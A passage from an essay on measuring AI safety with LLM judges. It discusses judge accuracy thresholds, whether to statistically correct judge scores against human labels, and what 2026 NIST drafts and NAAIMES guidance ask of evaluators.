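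How high J needs to be depends on the purpose. By the formula Lee and colleagues use, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs a J of about 0.71 to beat the same number of human labels at an unsafe rate of 50%, and about 0.92 at a rate of 5%. Laboratories with a weaker judge should try other models as the judge on the responses they have already labelled. If none is good enough, they should use the human hours to grade the system directly.

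Laboratories should also leave scores uncorrected when the calibration sample is very small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier work that found prediction-powered inference performs poorly with very few labelled examples. A laboratory with so few labels can still publish the raw score, but it should call it the judge's score and not the share of responses that are unsafe.

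### The dispute over correction

Lee and colleagues argue for correcting scores because judges differ in the size and direction of their bias, so some reported improvements may come from judging errors rather than better models. If the error rates still apply, a corrected score is closer on average to what humans would have found, and organisations with different judges can compare their results on one scale.

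A correction can hide a defective judge. Suppose a software fault cuts off long responses before the judge reads them, causing it to miss a quarter of the unsafe responses in every set. Multiplying its counts by 1.33 corrects the totals, so the study passes every test and nobody has a reason to look for the fault. But a company that used the same judge to block individual responses would still let through one unsafe response in four, and the correction would stop working as soon as a new model wrote longer answers.

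NFHA's housing evaluation had faults like this. Manual audits of the raw data were needed to find hallucinations and broken prompt templates that automated scoring had missed, and fitting a correction wouldn't have repaired either problem.

Correction also passes on the errors of the reference method. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders either agree or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure, and they treat the outcome as the truth. If tired raters overlook harm near the end of long transcripts, a judge that correctly reports 30% may look too strict next to a human result of 24%. Multiplying the judge's score by 0.8 would then reproduce the raters' error.

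Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives an example of a faulty reference from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Some of its answer keys were wrong, so agents that had confidently solved a task looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, almost all of the agents' scores for predicting their own success improved.

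These objections are stronger against publishing a corrected score alone than against correcting at all. If laboratories also publish the raw score and the coefficients, readers can see from a factor of 1.33 that the judge misses a lot, and they can ask why. D6708 claims only to improve agreement between two methods, and a corrected safety score offers no more than that. I think laboratories should correct a score when someone needs it on the human scale, after reading a sample of the disagreements and fixing whatever they can.

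### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two documents in 2026 on the statistics and practice of AI benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 in January, with comments open until March 31. The draft contains voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks.

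According to Princeton University, the draft identifies two sources of variation in a score, the model's varying answers and the choice of test items. It warns that prompt format and test conditions can add random or systematic variation that the statistical analysis may leave out. It encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and to qualify their claims. Item-level results would be especially useful for checking graders, because another laboratory could relabel the same responses and count the graders' misses and false alarms.

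AI 800-3, a report on statistical models, followed in February. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains the report's distinction between benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval. In the release example, R_XY concerns only the 2,000 responses the judge graded, so a claim about the system's future responses would have to include about another half point of standard error.

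The report recommends that evaluators state their statistical model and its assumptions. It demonstrates a hierarchical model on results from 22 language models, splitting the variation into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. This split helps measure a model's performance, but a judge that was equally lenient on every question would change neither part. An evaluator could therefore follow the method carefully and still publish a narrow interval around a biased score.

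NIST is also drafting broader documents. NIST (2026) invited comments from August 7 to October 6 on a draft of AI 200-2, which describes a testing framework called TEVV-Athlon. In 2025, NIST released an outline for a general standard on AI testing, meant to be used alongside the ISO/IEC international standards.

Under the NAAIMES guidance, published in July 2026, evaluators should validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, check the grader for bias, and keep logs of its work. The guidance lists several graders or rubrics, measures of agreement between raters, and prediction-powered inference as possible improvements. Results should come with standard errors or intervals.

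The guidance doesn't specify a minimum sample size, how many human panels to use, or how much disagreement is acceptable, so a single laboratory with one group of raters could follow it without learning anything about reproducibility. It is mainly for capability tests and excludes red-teaming, automated refusal tests and evaluations of how a model tends to behave. These cover much of the safety grading where laboratories would want a correction.

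NAAIMES recommends using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, so that evaluators compare the outputs and not differences in how graders judge them. This is good practice, but a single judge can still treat models differently, as happened in Fiedler's biology test. Evaluators therefore also need human labels for each model's outputs to find out whether the comparison is fair.
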